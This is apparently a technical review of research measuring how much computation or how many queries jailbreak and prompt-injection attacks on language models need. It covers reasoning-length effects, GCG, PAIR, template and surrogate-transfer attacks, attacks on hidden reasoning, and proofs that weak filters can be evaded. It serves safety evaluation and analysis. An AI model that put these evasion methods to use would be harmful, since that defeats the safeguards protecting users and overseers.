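In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker controlled that block and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. For a given amount of attacker resources, the attack's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In the times-seven task it rose at first, apparently because a model with very little time to reason couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction. Longer reasoning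 also brought the success rate to zero in most settings of a browsing task where the attacker planted instructions in a web page.

Longer reasoning also helped against published jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues combined 35 of them with 60 harmful requests and scored the worst tenth of the answers to each request. These scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

In another test, forty people tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They kept going until they had 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers then tried those prompts on the other levels.

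| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attacker's work roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest, which is one bit in cipher terms. Twenty successes per level are too few to distinguish the middle three. The table doesn't give a slope of attacker computation against defender computation, because the levels are settings rather than amounts of computation.

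### Where longer reasoning did not help

When the automated attacker could reword harmful requests freely, it needed only a few attempts to succeed at every level of reasoning. It often removed the harmful purpose from the request and asked for related general information. The judge then compared the answer with the original request and counted it as a success.

Zaremba and colleagues blame the mismatch between the judge and OpenAI's policies, since the model may have been right to answer the reworded request. This is plausible, and would mean the low work factor partly reflects the judge. But an attacker who gets useful information through an innocent-sounding question has still succeeded, even if the model was right to answer. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but it can't settle what an unclear rule should prohibit.

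An attacker can also influence how much the model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, although the prompt mostly failed on o1-preview. A developer could watch for unusually short reasoning.

Unusually long reasoning can also be a bad sign. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might learn to provoke. In Howe and colleagues' plot, the defender alone decides how much computation to use for defence, but here the attacker can raise or lower that amount.

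### Tests on open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated part of the study on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a reasoning budget of between 100 and 16,000 tokens. When a model reached the budget, they made it answer at once, and when it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning.

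More reasoning made most of the models better at resisting prompt injection and attempts to extract a secret from their instructions. QwQ-32B ignored 35% of injected instructions with the smallest reasoning budget and about 75% with the full budget, and the share of attempts in which it kept the secret rose from 60% to about 80%. Both tests gave the model explicit rules to follow, such as ignoring any instructions in a document.

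For harmful requests, by contrast, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% whether it had 100 tokens or 16,000, so giving the defender 160 times as many tokens had no measurable effect. The other models' refusal rates also changed little. The requests had no jailbreak added, so the test doesn't show whether more reasoning would have raised the number of attempts an attacker needs.

Wu and colleagues also challenged the OpenAI study's assumption that the attacker sees only the final answer. Many open-weight models show their reasoning, and unsafe text can appear there even when the final answer is a refusal. If each token has at least a small chance of being unsafe, longer reasoning is more likely to contain unsafe text. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning instead of the answer, more computation made the models less safe. The share of injection tests in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed clean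 fell from about 90% to below 20%. On harmful requests, the drop across models was 20 to 40 percentage points.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants the model to do something, so an idea in its reasoning may do no harm if the model then rejects it. But an attacker who wants forbidden information can read it in the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning helps, but Wu and colleagues point out that some models use outside tools while they reason, so an attack can have effects before there is a final answer to check. Attackers can also sometimes trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning.

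A later paper, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), hypothesizes that longer reasoning helps some models more than others because it adds more robustness when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, extra reasoning greatly helped models that were already fairly robust and helped weaker ones less, and differences in model size didn't account for this. If the hypothesis is right, adversarial training and longer reasoning strengthen each other, and measuring either alone understates the robustness a defender could get by combining them.

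In his 2024 talk, Gleave called the balance "very offense dominated", but his view has since shifted. A July 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, introduces him as "until recently fairly bearish" about defences against misuse, and mentions the rise of reasoning in explaining the change.

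## Computation needed to reach 50 percent success

Howe and colleagues had to set their target at 2% success because their trained classifiers failed so rarely. Chat models fail much more often, so a tester can measure how much computation an attacker needs to make the model comply with half of the requests on a list. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this in June 2026 for ten open-weight models. They take the idea of a work factor from classical security, and theirs is the most direct attempt so far to apply it to jailbreaks.

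### Counting the operations

A language model performs about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, for each of its parameters whenever it reads or writes a token. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2NL FLOP to process L tokens. GCG also has to work backwards through the model to find which changes to the text would help, and a backward pass takes about 4NL, twice as much as a forward one. The total for one step of an attack covers every model that takes part:

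$$F_{\text{step}} \approx 2N_{\text{target}}L_{\text{target}} + 2N_{\text{attacker}}L_{\text{attacker}} + 2N_{\text{judge}}L_{\text{judge}} + \text{gradient work}$$

The attacker term is zero unless a second model rewrites the request, and only GCG requires computing gradients. If a target model with 8 billion parameters processes 500 tokens, its share of the computation is 2 × (8 × 10^9) × 500 = 8 × 10^12 FLOP, or 8 TFLOPs.

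Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks, GCG, PAIR, and JailBroken, the last of which cycles through a pool of fixed templates. They used 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Each attack had at most ten steps per request and stopped at the first answer that the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, marked as unsafe.

Limiting the attack to one step, then two, and so on up to ten gives ten points, each showing the average computation used and the share of requests broken. Joining these points gives a risk-compute curve, which is an attack curve with TFLOPs on the horizontal axis. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise the curve by its compute to 50% risk (C@0.5), which is the computation at which it reaches 50%, and its average efficiency, which is the risk an attacker gains per TFLOP.

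C@0.5 is nearly the same as W(50%), but should be somewhat lower. W(50%) is the most computation an attacker may use on any one request, while C@0.5 is an average over requests, including some where the attack succeeded early.

The average efficiency adds little to C@0.5 when the curve reaches 50%. In all 24 such cases on JailbreakBench, it is within 20% of 0.5 divided by C@0.5. The average efficiency is more useful for comparing attacks whose curves never reach 50%. On one version of the Tulu3 model, neither GCG nor PAIR broke half of the requests, but PAIR increased risk about five times as much per TFLOP as GCG did.

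### Four stages of training

Tulu3 is useful for this kind of test because its developers released the model at each stage of training. The base version has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table gives the TFLOPs needed to reach 50% success on JailbreakBench, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

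| Tulu3, 8 billion parameters | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.0 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.0 (100%) |
| After SFT | not reached (34%) | not reached (40%) | 51.8 (51%) |
| After DPO | 482.9 (58%) | 88.6 (74%) | 37.1 (73%) |
| After RLVR | 494.1 (58%) | 83.4 (78%) | 27.3 (88%) |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave the model most of its resistance, and later training removed some of it. Breaking the final version with templates takes about half as much computation as breaking the SFT version. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that resistance fell because the preference data contained few attacks and because rewarding a model only for correct answers can make it less likely to refuse. The same pattern appeared on HarmBench, and Tulu3's developers had also seen safety decline in the later stages of training.

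Some of the smaller differences are unreliable. Ehghaghi and colleagues call the rise from 482.9 to 494.1 TFLOPs under GCG notable, but each figure has a margin of error of more than 20. The entry of 51.8 is also unreliable, because templates broke 51% of requests on that version, give or take four points, and a slightly lower success rate would have changed the entry to "not reached". Near the 50% threshold, a small change in the success rate can move the work factor from a finite number to infinity.

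### Size and running cost

On HarmBench, GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% success on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter one. Templates needed only 2.8 times as much (22.8 TFLOPs, up from 8.2). Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are "genuinely more resistant" to GCG but almost as exposed to templates as smaller ones.

Much of the increase comes from model size rather than resistance. By the 2NL formula, a model 15 times larger takes 15 times as much computation to process the same text, so it would appear 15 times harder to break even if the attack succeeded at the same step on both models. The Qwen2.5 models differ in size by about that factor, so added resistance accounts for a factor of only 20/15, or about 1.3, in GCG's 20-fold increase.

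The true factor is probably higher than 1.3, because the total includes the judge. The same 8-billion-parameter judge is used for every target, so it adds the same amount of computation per step whatever the target's size, which inflates the small model's figure proportionally more. GCG also broke fewer requests in ten steps as model size increased, down from 99% to 73%. The larger model resists GCG better, but by much less than a factor of 20.

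Templates show the judge's effect more clearly. On JailbreakBench, the three Qwen2.5 models needed 8.5, 14.9 and 23.2 TFLOPs. If n is the model's size in billions of parameters, these figures fit a straight line to within about half a TFLOP:

$$C_{@0.5} \approx 7.7 + 2.2\,n$$

We would expect a line like this if every model took the same number of steps to break. The constant would be the compute used for judging, and the second term the compute used to run the target. Three points are too few to prove this, but they provide no evidence that size made the models harder to break with templates.

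Whether a model's running cost should count toward its strength depends on who pays it. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware pays all of it, while one who uses a company's service pays a price per token and the company does the computing. The company also pays the higher running cost for every ordinary user, so the attacker's work has not grown relative to the defender's. Cryptographers avoid the issue by counting trial encryptions, so making each encryption 15 times slower does not raise a cipher's rating in bits.

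Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) discuss a related problem with filters that block unnatural text in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. A developer could use the language model itself to measure how natural each request looks, but an attacker would then have to run the model on every trial string. They worried that such a filter would look strong because attacks on it take a lot of computation, even though the attacks still work. They used a table of word-pair frequencies instead, which takes almost no computation to consult.

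Beyer and colleagues divide FLOP by the number of parameters when they compare models, to adjust for the compute each model takes to run. That works if the count covers only the target. The template figures above also include the judge, so dividing them this way would give 17 TFLOPs per billion parameters for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 3.3 for the largest, making the largest look five times weaker. Reporting the number of steps next to the TFLOPs would be simpler.

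### The cheapest attack sets the work factor

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with SafeRL, a version of the model that its developers had trained further to resist harmful requests. The extra training had made the model easier to break with GCG. On HarmBench, GCG reached 50% success on SafeRL after 189 TFLOPs, but never reached 50% on the original model within ten steps. On JailbreakBench, GCG's success rate rose from 28% on the original model to 63% on SafeRL.

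They attribute this to SafeRL's training data, which contained attacks written in ordinary language and nothing resembling the strings GCG produces. The other two attacks fit this explanation, since both mostly use ordinary language and both became harder. On JailbreakBench, PAIR needed 59.1 TFLOPs to reach 50% success on SafeRL, compared with 37.6 on the original model, and templates needed 29.4 compared with 24.2.

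The GCG result doesn't change the work factor, however, because a work factor is the least computation an attacker needs, and templates needed the least on both versions. By that measure SafeRL is about a fifth stronger than the original. Templates also reached 50% success with the least computation on all nine models that Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked directly, so the 20-fold increase under GCG doesn't affect Qwen2.5's work factor either. That increase would matter only if a developer found a way to block the templates.

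An average over all requests can also hide weak spots. With templates, SafeRL needed about five times as much computation to break on harassment requests as on cybercrime. On JailbreakBench the widest gap was about threefold, between requests for expert advice and requests that violate someone's privacy. In a few categories, including cybercrime, an attacker gained more risk per TFLOP on SafeRL than on the original model. (The paper contradicts itself about misinformation, which appears among the largest improvements in the text and among the losses in a caption.)

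These category figures rest on only ten JailbreakBench requests each, so each C@0.5 depends on the computation at which the fifth request succeeds. The direction of the differences between categories is still believable, because companies' training data cover some harms much more heavily than others. A developer worried about cybercrime should measure a work factor for cybercrime, because the average will overstate the model's robustness to those requests.

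### Searching on a smaller model

GCG needs the target's weights, which most companies keep private. An attacker can get around this by running the search on an open-weight model, called a surrogate, and sending the finished string to the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the surrogate and Qwen3-8B as the target, which they treated as closed although its weights are public. Each search step on the surrogate takes about a sixteenth of the computation it would take on the target.

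The strings worked on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off well below 50%, so C@0.5 was infinite. Ehghaghi and colleagues infer that success was limited by how well a string transfers from one model to another, and that more computation would not raise that limit.

Ten steps are too few to settle that, because GCG changes about one token per step, and in the paper's worked example the string was still changing at the tenth step. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps. A longer search, or one that optimized strings against several surrogates at once, might reach a higher maximum success rate.

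The low-compute search is still efficient for an attacker who doesn't mind which requests succeed. On HarmBench, the transferred strings increased risk by 4.9 thousandths per TFLOP, compared with 0.9 for direct GCG attacks on Qwen3-4B, a model half the size of the target, Qwen3-8B. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't attack Qwen3-8B directly, so we don't know how much compute the surrogate saved on that model.

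### Checking the figures

The computation totals don't match the formula. With the token lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues state, one template step against an 8-billion-parameter model uses about 2,250 tokens across the target and the judge, which should take about 36 TFLOPs. Yet they report that reaching 50% success on HarmBench against the base version of Tulu3 takes 9.2 TFLOPs, about a quarter of one step.

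Drawing the curve from zero can't explain this. Even if the first step broke every request, a straight line from the origin would reach 50% success at half the computation of one step, or 18 TFLOPs.

As a second check, templates succeeded on 51% of JailbreakBench requests against the SFT version of Tulu3 within ten steps, so the success rate reached 50% at about the tenth. The requests that never succeeded used all ten steps, so the average request used between five and ten. Dividing 51.8 TFLOPs by those numbers gives 5 to 10 TFLOPs per step. The reported results are consistent with one another, but not with the figure of 36.

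The appendices describe the attacks and the judge in detail without explaining the difference. Perhaps the stated lengths are upper limits and the results use the real lengths, which were shorter. In that case, 9 TFLOPs is enough to process only about 560 tokens in all, and the judge's instructions take up about 250 of them. Since the target writes each answer and the judge then reads it, answers could be only roughly 130 tokens long. Some of the sample answers in the appendix are more than twice that length.

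The GCG figures also look low. According to Beyer and colleagues, one GCG step takes 92 times as much computation as sampling a 256-token answer, which is well over 300 TFLOPs for an 8-billion-parameter model. Ehghaghi and colleagues report 60 TFLOPs for the whole attack on the base version of Tulu3. GCG normally tries hundreds of candidate strings in each step, so Ehghaghi and colleagues either tried far fewer or did not count them all.

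If the same rule applied to every model, the comparisons between models are still valid, but the absolute figures aren't reliable enough to convert into money or bits. Bits would be misleading even if the figures were reliable. A single data-centre graphics processor can perform the largest entry in the Tulu3 table, 494 TFLOPs, in a second or two, yet that is about 2^49 operations, which sounds close to the 56 bits of DES. If the unit is an attempt instead, the attack took at most ten steps, or about three bits.

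The judge also seems to have counted some harmless answers as jailbreaks. It received the attacker's latest wording instead of the original request. In one of the paper's worked examples, PAIR's first prompt is about illegal downloading, but after nine rewrites the prompt is about how to share open-source software. The target gives instructions, and the judge records a jailbreak. Errors like this, whose frequency is unknown, make PAIR appear to need less computation than it does.

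### Curves that level off

Three months earlier, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, had put four families of attack on a single FLOP axis: optimisation, rewriting by a language model, repeated sampling, and genetic search, which combines and mutates earlier prompts. They fitted each curve of success against computation with a saturating exponential, which rises quickly at first and then flattens out below a ceiling. In the notation used here, a curve of this type is

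$$S(C) = S_{\max}\left(1-e^{-C/c}\right)$$

where S_max is the ceiling and c sets how fast the curve approaches it. Solving for C gives the work factor:

$$W(\tau) = c\,\ln\frac{S_{\max}}{S_{\max}-\tau} \quad \text{if } \tau < S_{\max}$$

For an invented attack with a ceiling of 80% and c = 100 TFLOPs, the work factors are:

| Target success rate τ | 50% | 70% | 79% | 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
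| Computation needed | 98 TFLOPs | 208 TFLOPs | 438 TFLOPs | never |

The last entry is infinite because the attack runs out of templates to try, and it should not be read as a property of the model. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested several sets of fixed templates on models that always give the same answer to the same text, so the success rate for a set of eight templates cannot rise after the eighth attempt. One such set, DeepInception, broke 3.5% of requests on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, while CodeAttack broke 96% of the same requests with the same number of templates.

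An attacker who reaches one attack's ceiling will switch to another. The model's work factor is the minimum over all attacks, so an infinite value for one attack doesn't affect it once any other attack reaches the target success rate τ. The result is informative about the model only if every attack levels off below τ, and even then it is censored.

A success curve that appears flat may still be rising. In the earlier forecasting example, an attack succeeded on 90% of requests after 200 attempts and, if the exponent α was 0.25, reached 95% after 3,200. Over the first 200 attempts, that curve looks much like a saturating exponential. A tester who fitted a saturating exponential could easily place the ceiling a little above 90% and report W(95%) as infinite, when the attacker needed only 16 times as many attempts. The choice between a saturating curve and a power law can completely determine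 the estimate of W(95%), but it has little effect on W(50%), which most tests observe directly.

### Which attacks are cheapest

Wang and colleagues found that prompting methods, in which a language model or a template changes the wording, usually needed less computation than optimisation methods. To find out why, they started both types from the same prompt and compared their next steps. The prompting methods made more progress and produced more natural-looking text. Misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harm.

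Boreiko and colleagues had found the opposite. They also counted total FLOP, and tested the attacks on ten open-weight models. On average, PAIR succeeded on 13% of requests, GCG on 28%, and PRS, which tries random changes to a string of added text, on 89%. Their filter for unnatural text blocked the original GCG and PRS strings, but after they adapted the attacks to get past it, GCG still succeeded on 24% of requests and PRS on 82%.

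Part of the disagreement comes from how each study classifies attacks. PRS searches for an effective string, but it places the request inside a template that a person wrote beforehand. The FLOP count excludes the hours spent writing the template, though that work may be why the attack is so effective.

The size of the budget also matters. Templates can work on the first attempt, while GCG needs many steps to build a string. Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped after ten steps, which is very early in a GCG run.

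How an attacker divides computation between optimizing a prompt and sampling answers can matter more than which attack they choose. Researchers usually run GCG for hundreds of steps and then sample one answer, although a sample takes much less computation than a step. Beyer and colleagues tried other divisions against Llama 3.1 8B. The last column uses their estimate that one GCG step takes as much computation as 92 samples.

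| GCG steps | Answers sampled | Requests broken | Computation, in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 37% | about 23,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 46% | about 510 |
| 250 | 50 | 79% | about 23,050 |

Attacking with five steps and 50 sampled answers succeeded on more requests than using 250 steps and one answer, with about a forty-fifth of the computation. In other cases, more sampling cut the computation needed for the same success rate by a factor of up to 100, or between six and seven bits. Beyer and colleagues also found that most of the attacks they tried hardly improved the prompt over successive steps and owed much of their success to the number of answers sampled during the attack. A FLOP figure for GCG with its standard settings is therefore a loose upper bound on the work GCG requires.

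### One total or separate counts

He and colleagues published their paper in August 2026, partly in reply to Ehghaghi and colleagues and to Wang and colleagues. They object to adding up the target's, the attacker's and the judge's computation as if an attacker could trade one for another. A thousand messages to the target may get the attacker's account suspended, while the company can't see a thousand rewrites on the attacker's own computer, even though the two could use the same number of FLOP. Outsiders also can't apply the 2NL formula to closed models, because they don't know the number of parameters.

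One proposal is to count target calls, meaning answers that the attacker obtains from the target, and to report calls to the attacker's own model separately. Any black-box attack has to call its target, and a tester can count the calls exactly. The proposal's experiments gave 11 attacks up to 100 calls per request on each of five models, with Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the judge.

The ranking of the attacks changed with the number of calls allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, which uses a language model to explore a branching tree of rewrites, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. On average over the five models, Best-of-N beat all but one of the attacks that used a language model.

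The exception was ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and sets it inside a scenario such as a piece of code to complete. It broke 98.7% of requests and used only 3.9 target calls on average, but it may rewrite a request many times on the attacker's side before it sends anything. PAIR needed more target calls and far fewer rewrites. Plots by He and colleagues show both counts at success rates of 30%, 60% and 90%, which in effect gives each attack a two-number work factor. No attack driven by a language model had the lowest value for both counts at every success rate.

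Counting target calls also has limitations, some of which He and colleagues acknowledge. A call may contain ten tokens or a hundred thousand, and the count leaves out both the price of those tokens and the work of writing templates. The surrogate attack would seem to take almost no work, because its search runs on the surrogate model, even though that search accounts for nearly all of the attack's FLOPs.

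*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit for jailbreak research, records the number of model runs, the time taken and the FLOP for each attack, and it separates the computation used to find a prompt from the computation used to sample answers to it. Best-of-N uses almost all of its computation on sampling and GCG uses almost all of its on the search, so a single total would not show which of the two suits an attacker who has a fast computer but can make only a few calls to the target.

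Even a carefully measured work factor depends on the code that runs the attack. The toolkit's developers found that existing versions of GCG sometimes settled on token sequences that nobody could produce by typing text. Correcting this and related errors raised the attack's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same attack, requests and model weights. Measuring a work factor with the older code would therefore have overstated it.

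## Theoretical limits: information per query and filters weaker than the model

Every work factor so far is a measured upper bound, which a better attack could lower. A proved lower bound would hold for every attack that meets the proof's assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask anyone proposing an AI safeguard to distinguish "proved guarantees from measured reliability and untested expectation", and jailbreak tests provide only measured reliability.

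Cryptographers have not proved a minimum amount of work for breaking AES or RSA either. A proof that no fast attack exists on schemes of this kind would also show that P does not equal NP, which means that some problems take far longer to solve than their solutions take to check. That question was still open on 28 November, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). Cryptographers therefore prove that nobody can break a scheme quickly if a certain mathematical problem is hard, but that condition may turn out to be false. US security agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, though with no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

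Some proofs avoid such conditions by relying on limits to the attacker's information instead of computing power. Shannon showed in 1949 that if a random key is as long as the message and is used only once, an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the content from the encrypted text, even with unlimited computing power. One group has attempted a proof of this kind for language models.

### Bits leaked per query

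Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat an attack as an attempt to learn a hidden fact, T, from a model's replies. T could be the text of the model's secret instructions or the answer to a yes-or-no question. Z stands for everything the attacker sees after one query: the answer and, on some services, the model's reasoning or the probability it gave each token. The mutual information between Z and T is the amount by which one reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T, on average:

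$$I(Z;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid Z)$$

H(T) is the uncertainty before the reply and H(T | Z) is what remains after it. A reply that settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question leaks 1 bit, and an irrelevant reply leaks none. (These bits measure information, whereas a cipher's bits of security are the logarithm of an amount of work.)

Kaneko and Baldwin state that an attacker who accepts a chance ε of being wrong needs at least this many queries:

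$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

For ε = 1%, the numerator is log2(100), or 6.64 bits. If each reply leaks 0.0066 bits, the attacker needs about 1,000 queries. If each reply leaked ten times as much, the attacker would need about 100. Lowering ε to 0.01% at the original leakage rate would only double the number of queries, to about 2,000.

The proof has three steps.

1. To name T with an error rate of at most ε, the attacker must have received a certain amount of information about it. A standard result called Fano's inequality gives the amount.
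2. The information from N replies is at most N times the largest leak that any single prompt can cause, even if the attacker chooses each prompt after reading the earlier replies.
3. N times that leak must therefore be at least the amount from step 1, which Kaneko and Baldwin put at log2(1/ε).

### A gap in the proof

The third step fails when T is a yes-or-no fact. Such a fact contains at most 1 bit, so nobody can need 6.64 bits to learn it. If the two answers are equally likely, Fano's inequality supports only a weaker bound:

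$$N \ge \frac{1-h(\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}, \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

At ε = 1% and 0.0066 bits per reply, this gives 139 queries instead of about 1,000. The result never exceeds 152 queries, however small ε becomes.

A biased coin shows that the original bound is too high. Suppose a coin lands heads 54.8% of the time if T is "yes" and 45.2% if T is "no". Each toss leaks about 0.0066 bits, so the bound requires about 1,000 tosses to identify T with 99% accuracy, but about 600 are enough. Someone who stops as soon as heads and tails differ by 24 gets the same accuracy after about 250 tosses on average. Kaneko and Baldwin use this type of stopping rule to argue that an attacker can match their minimum, but here the rule needs only about a quarter of that minimum.

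The bound does work for longer secrets. If T is one of K equally likely strings, and each reply gives a fresh, independent hint about it, the paper derives

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K-1}{I(Z;T)}$$

At ε = 1%, this bound is at least as strong as the original once K reaches about 211. A model's hidden instructions could be any of far more than 211 strings, so an attacker trying to extract them does face a minimum of this kind, provided the leak per reply is known.

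Neither version fits jailbreaks well. The proof assumes that T is a fixed secret and that every reply gives a hint about it. For jailbreaks, however, Kaneko and Baldwin define T as whether the attack succeeded, which depends on the attacker's latest prompt. The attacker only needs to get a harmful answer, not learn a secret, and a good template may do that on the first try. The bound also doesn't count what the attacker may have learned from another model or a published jailbreak.

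### Experiments on seven models

Kaneko and Baldwin tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They tried to jailbreak all seven. On the five open-weight OLMo and Llama models, they also tried to extract hidden instructions and recover articles they had trained the models to forget. They used GCG and PAIR, which adapt to the model's replies, and simple, non-adaptive paraphrasing. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries.

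The table gives the paper's overall results for the number of queries needed. The last column shows the leak per reply that would produce each number under the original formula with ε = 1%.

| What the attacker sees | Queries needed | Implied leak per reply |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | about 1,000 | 0.0066 bits |
| The answer and token probabilities | about 100 | 0.066 bits |
| The answer and the full reasoning | a few dozen | about 0.2 bits |

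These differences are useful to a company deciding what to show its users, whether or not the theorem holds. Token probabilities help GCG in particular because they show how close a prompt came to working, which GCG would otherwise have to estimate from sampled answers.

The number of queries also varied with the estimated leak as the formula predicts. On logarithmic scales, the adaptive attacks gave slopes between −0.97 and −1.03 for the seven models. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leak halves the number of queries. For paraphrasing, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, as expected of an attack that does not use the information it receives. Making the models' answers less random reduced the leak and raised the number of queries, but the slope stayed near −1.

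A slope of −1 supports the inverse relationship but not the numerator of 6.64 bits, because the slope would be the same if the true minimum were a seventh of the stated one.

The jailbreak counts also have weaknesses. The researchers counted an answer as a success if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged it in any category of harm, which doesn't establish that the answer gave the attacker what they requested. The paper's conclusion describes a drop from "thousands of queries to tens", but the counts are censored at 2,000, so the exact number is unknown for any attack that needed more.

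A defender would also have to know the leak to use the formula as a guarantee. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a neural network to estimate it by three methods and took the highest result. They call this choice conservative because each method gives a lower bound on the leak. But a lower bound is optimistic for a defender, because the leak is in the denominator and underestimating it makes the model look harder to attack. If the true leak were twice the estimate, the 1,000 queries would become 500.

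The estimates also cover only the prompts the researchers tried, while the theorem uses the largest leak any prompt could cause. A new attack might find a prompt that leaks far more. The number therefore depends on the attack and the visible signal, like an ordinary measured work factor. Counting every bit a reply can hold would avoid measurement, but the resulting minimum would be less than one query, because a 100-token reply from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can hold about 1,660 bits.

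### Filters that run faster than the model

The separate filters that screen prompts are usually much smaller than the models behind them, because a large filter would delay every reply and add to its cost. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, such a filter can't always catch harmful prompts.

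In outline, working out what a text means can take a known amount of computation. If the model can do that much computation but the filter cannot, the filter has to decide whether to block the text without knowing what the model will understand. Ball and colleagues also prove that harmful prompts can look exactly like innocent ones to any filter that is much faster than the model, so blocking everything that looks strange does not solve the problem. Such a filter has to either let the harmful prompts through or block innocent ones too.

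The result requires the filter to accept innocent prompts nearly always, since a filter could otherwise stop every attack by blocking everything. It also requires innocent prompts to vary widely. A service that accepted only a short list of fixed questions could filter prompts perfectly by checking them against the list.

The proof's main assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but nobody can solve it without a set amount of step-by-step computation, however many processors they use. The later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If P equalled NP, one-way functions would not exist and the proof would no longer apply. Hard mathematical problems protect the attacker's message from the defender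 here, which reverses the usual roles.

The 2025 version includes results for stronger filters, but these results need different assumptions. In the table, a filter is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

| What the filter checks | Filters covered | Assumption | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | much faster than the model | time-lock puzzles | none |
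| Prompts | any efficient filter | one-way functions | the model and the attacker share a secret key |
| Prompts | any efficient filter | public-key encryption | the model has a public key |
| Answers | any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | time-lock puzzles | the harm is hard to recognise |

The second and third rows describe a model that helps the attacker, which is more unusual than an ordinary jailbreak. The situation in the first row requires no cooperation or shared secret.

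The filter must be "much faster" than the model, which is a demanding condition. If the model takes t steps, the proof typically covers filters that take up to about t^c steps, where c is between 0 and 1 and depends on the puzzle. With c = 0.5 and a model that takes 10^12 steps, it would cover filters limited to about a million steps, but not one that used a tenth of the model's computation. The 2026 version nevertheless concludes that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability". That is a reasonable opinion about priorities, but the theorem does not prove it.

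The theorem also establishes only that filtering fails for at least one model. Ball and colleagues designed that model for the proof, with a special mode for uncovering hidden requests, and in the 2025 version they call its behaviour "contrived and deliberately pathological". They reply that an outside filter has to work without information about the model's internals, so one such model is enough to rule out a general guarantee. This is correct, but a company can't use it to determine whether its own filter will fail on its own model.

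Press coverage lost this distinction. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any filter-based system and any future technology. It also reports that researchers inspired by the proof got forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots with a much simpler method of hiding requests. These successes show that the weakness exists in some products, but they are empirical results and do not follow from the theorem.

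### What remains possible for defenders

A filter that checks answers has an advantage because most attackers want something they can read and use. If the answer contains plain instructions for making a weapon, the filter can read them too. Ball and colleagues accept that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. Their impossibility result concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain clients. In the proof, recognising that an answer is harmful takes more computation than the filter can do, but someone using the answer later can do that computation.

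Amer and colleagues study output filters with unlimited running time. They prove that if a model can produce every possible string, a perfect filter exists only when some algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the rules. Some rules have no such algorithm, such as a rule against outputting any program that would ever perform a harmful action. But a real model has a maximum answer length, so its possible outputs are finite and a perfect filter exists in principle, for example as a huge list of forbidden answers. Amer and colleagues cite Ball's result as evidence that a filter can exist in principle and still take too much computation to run.

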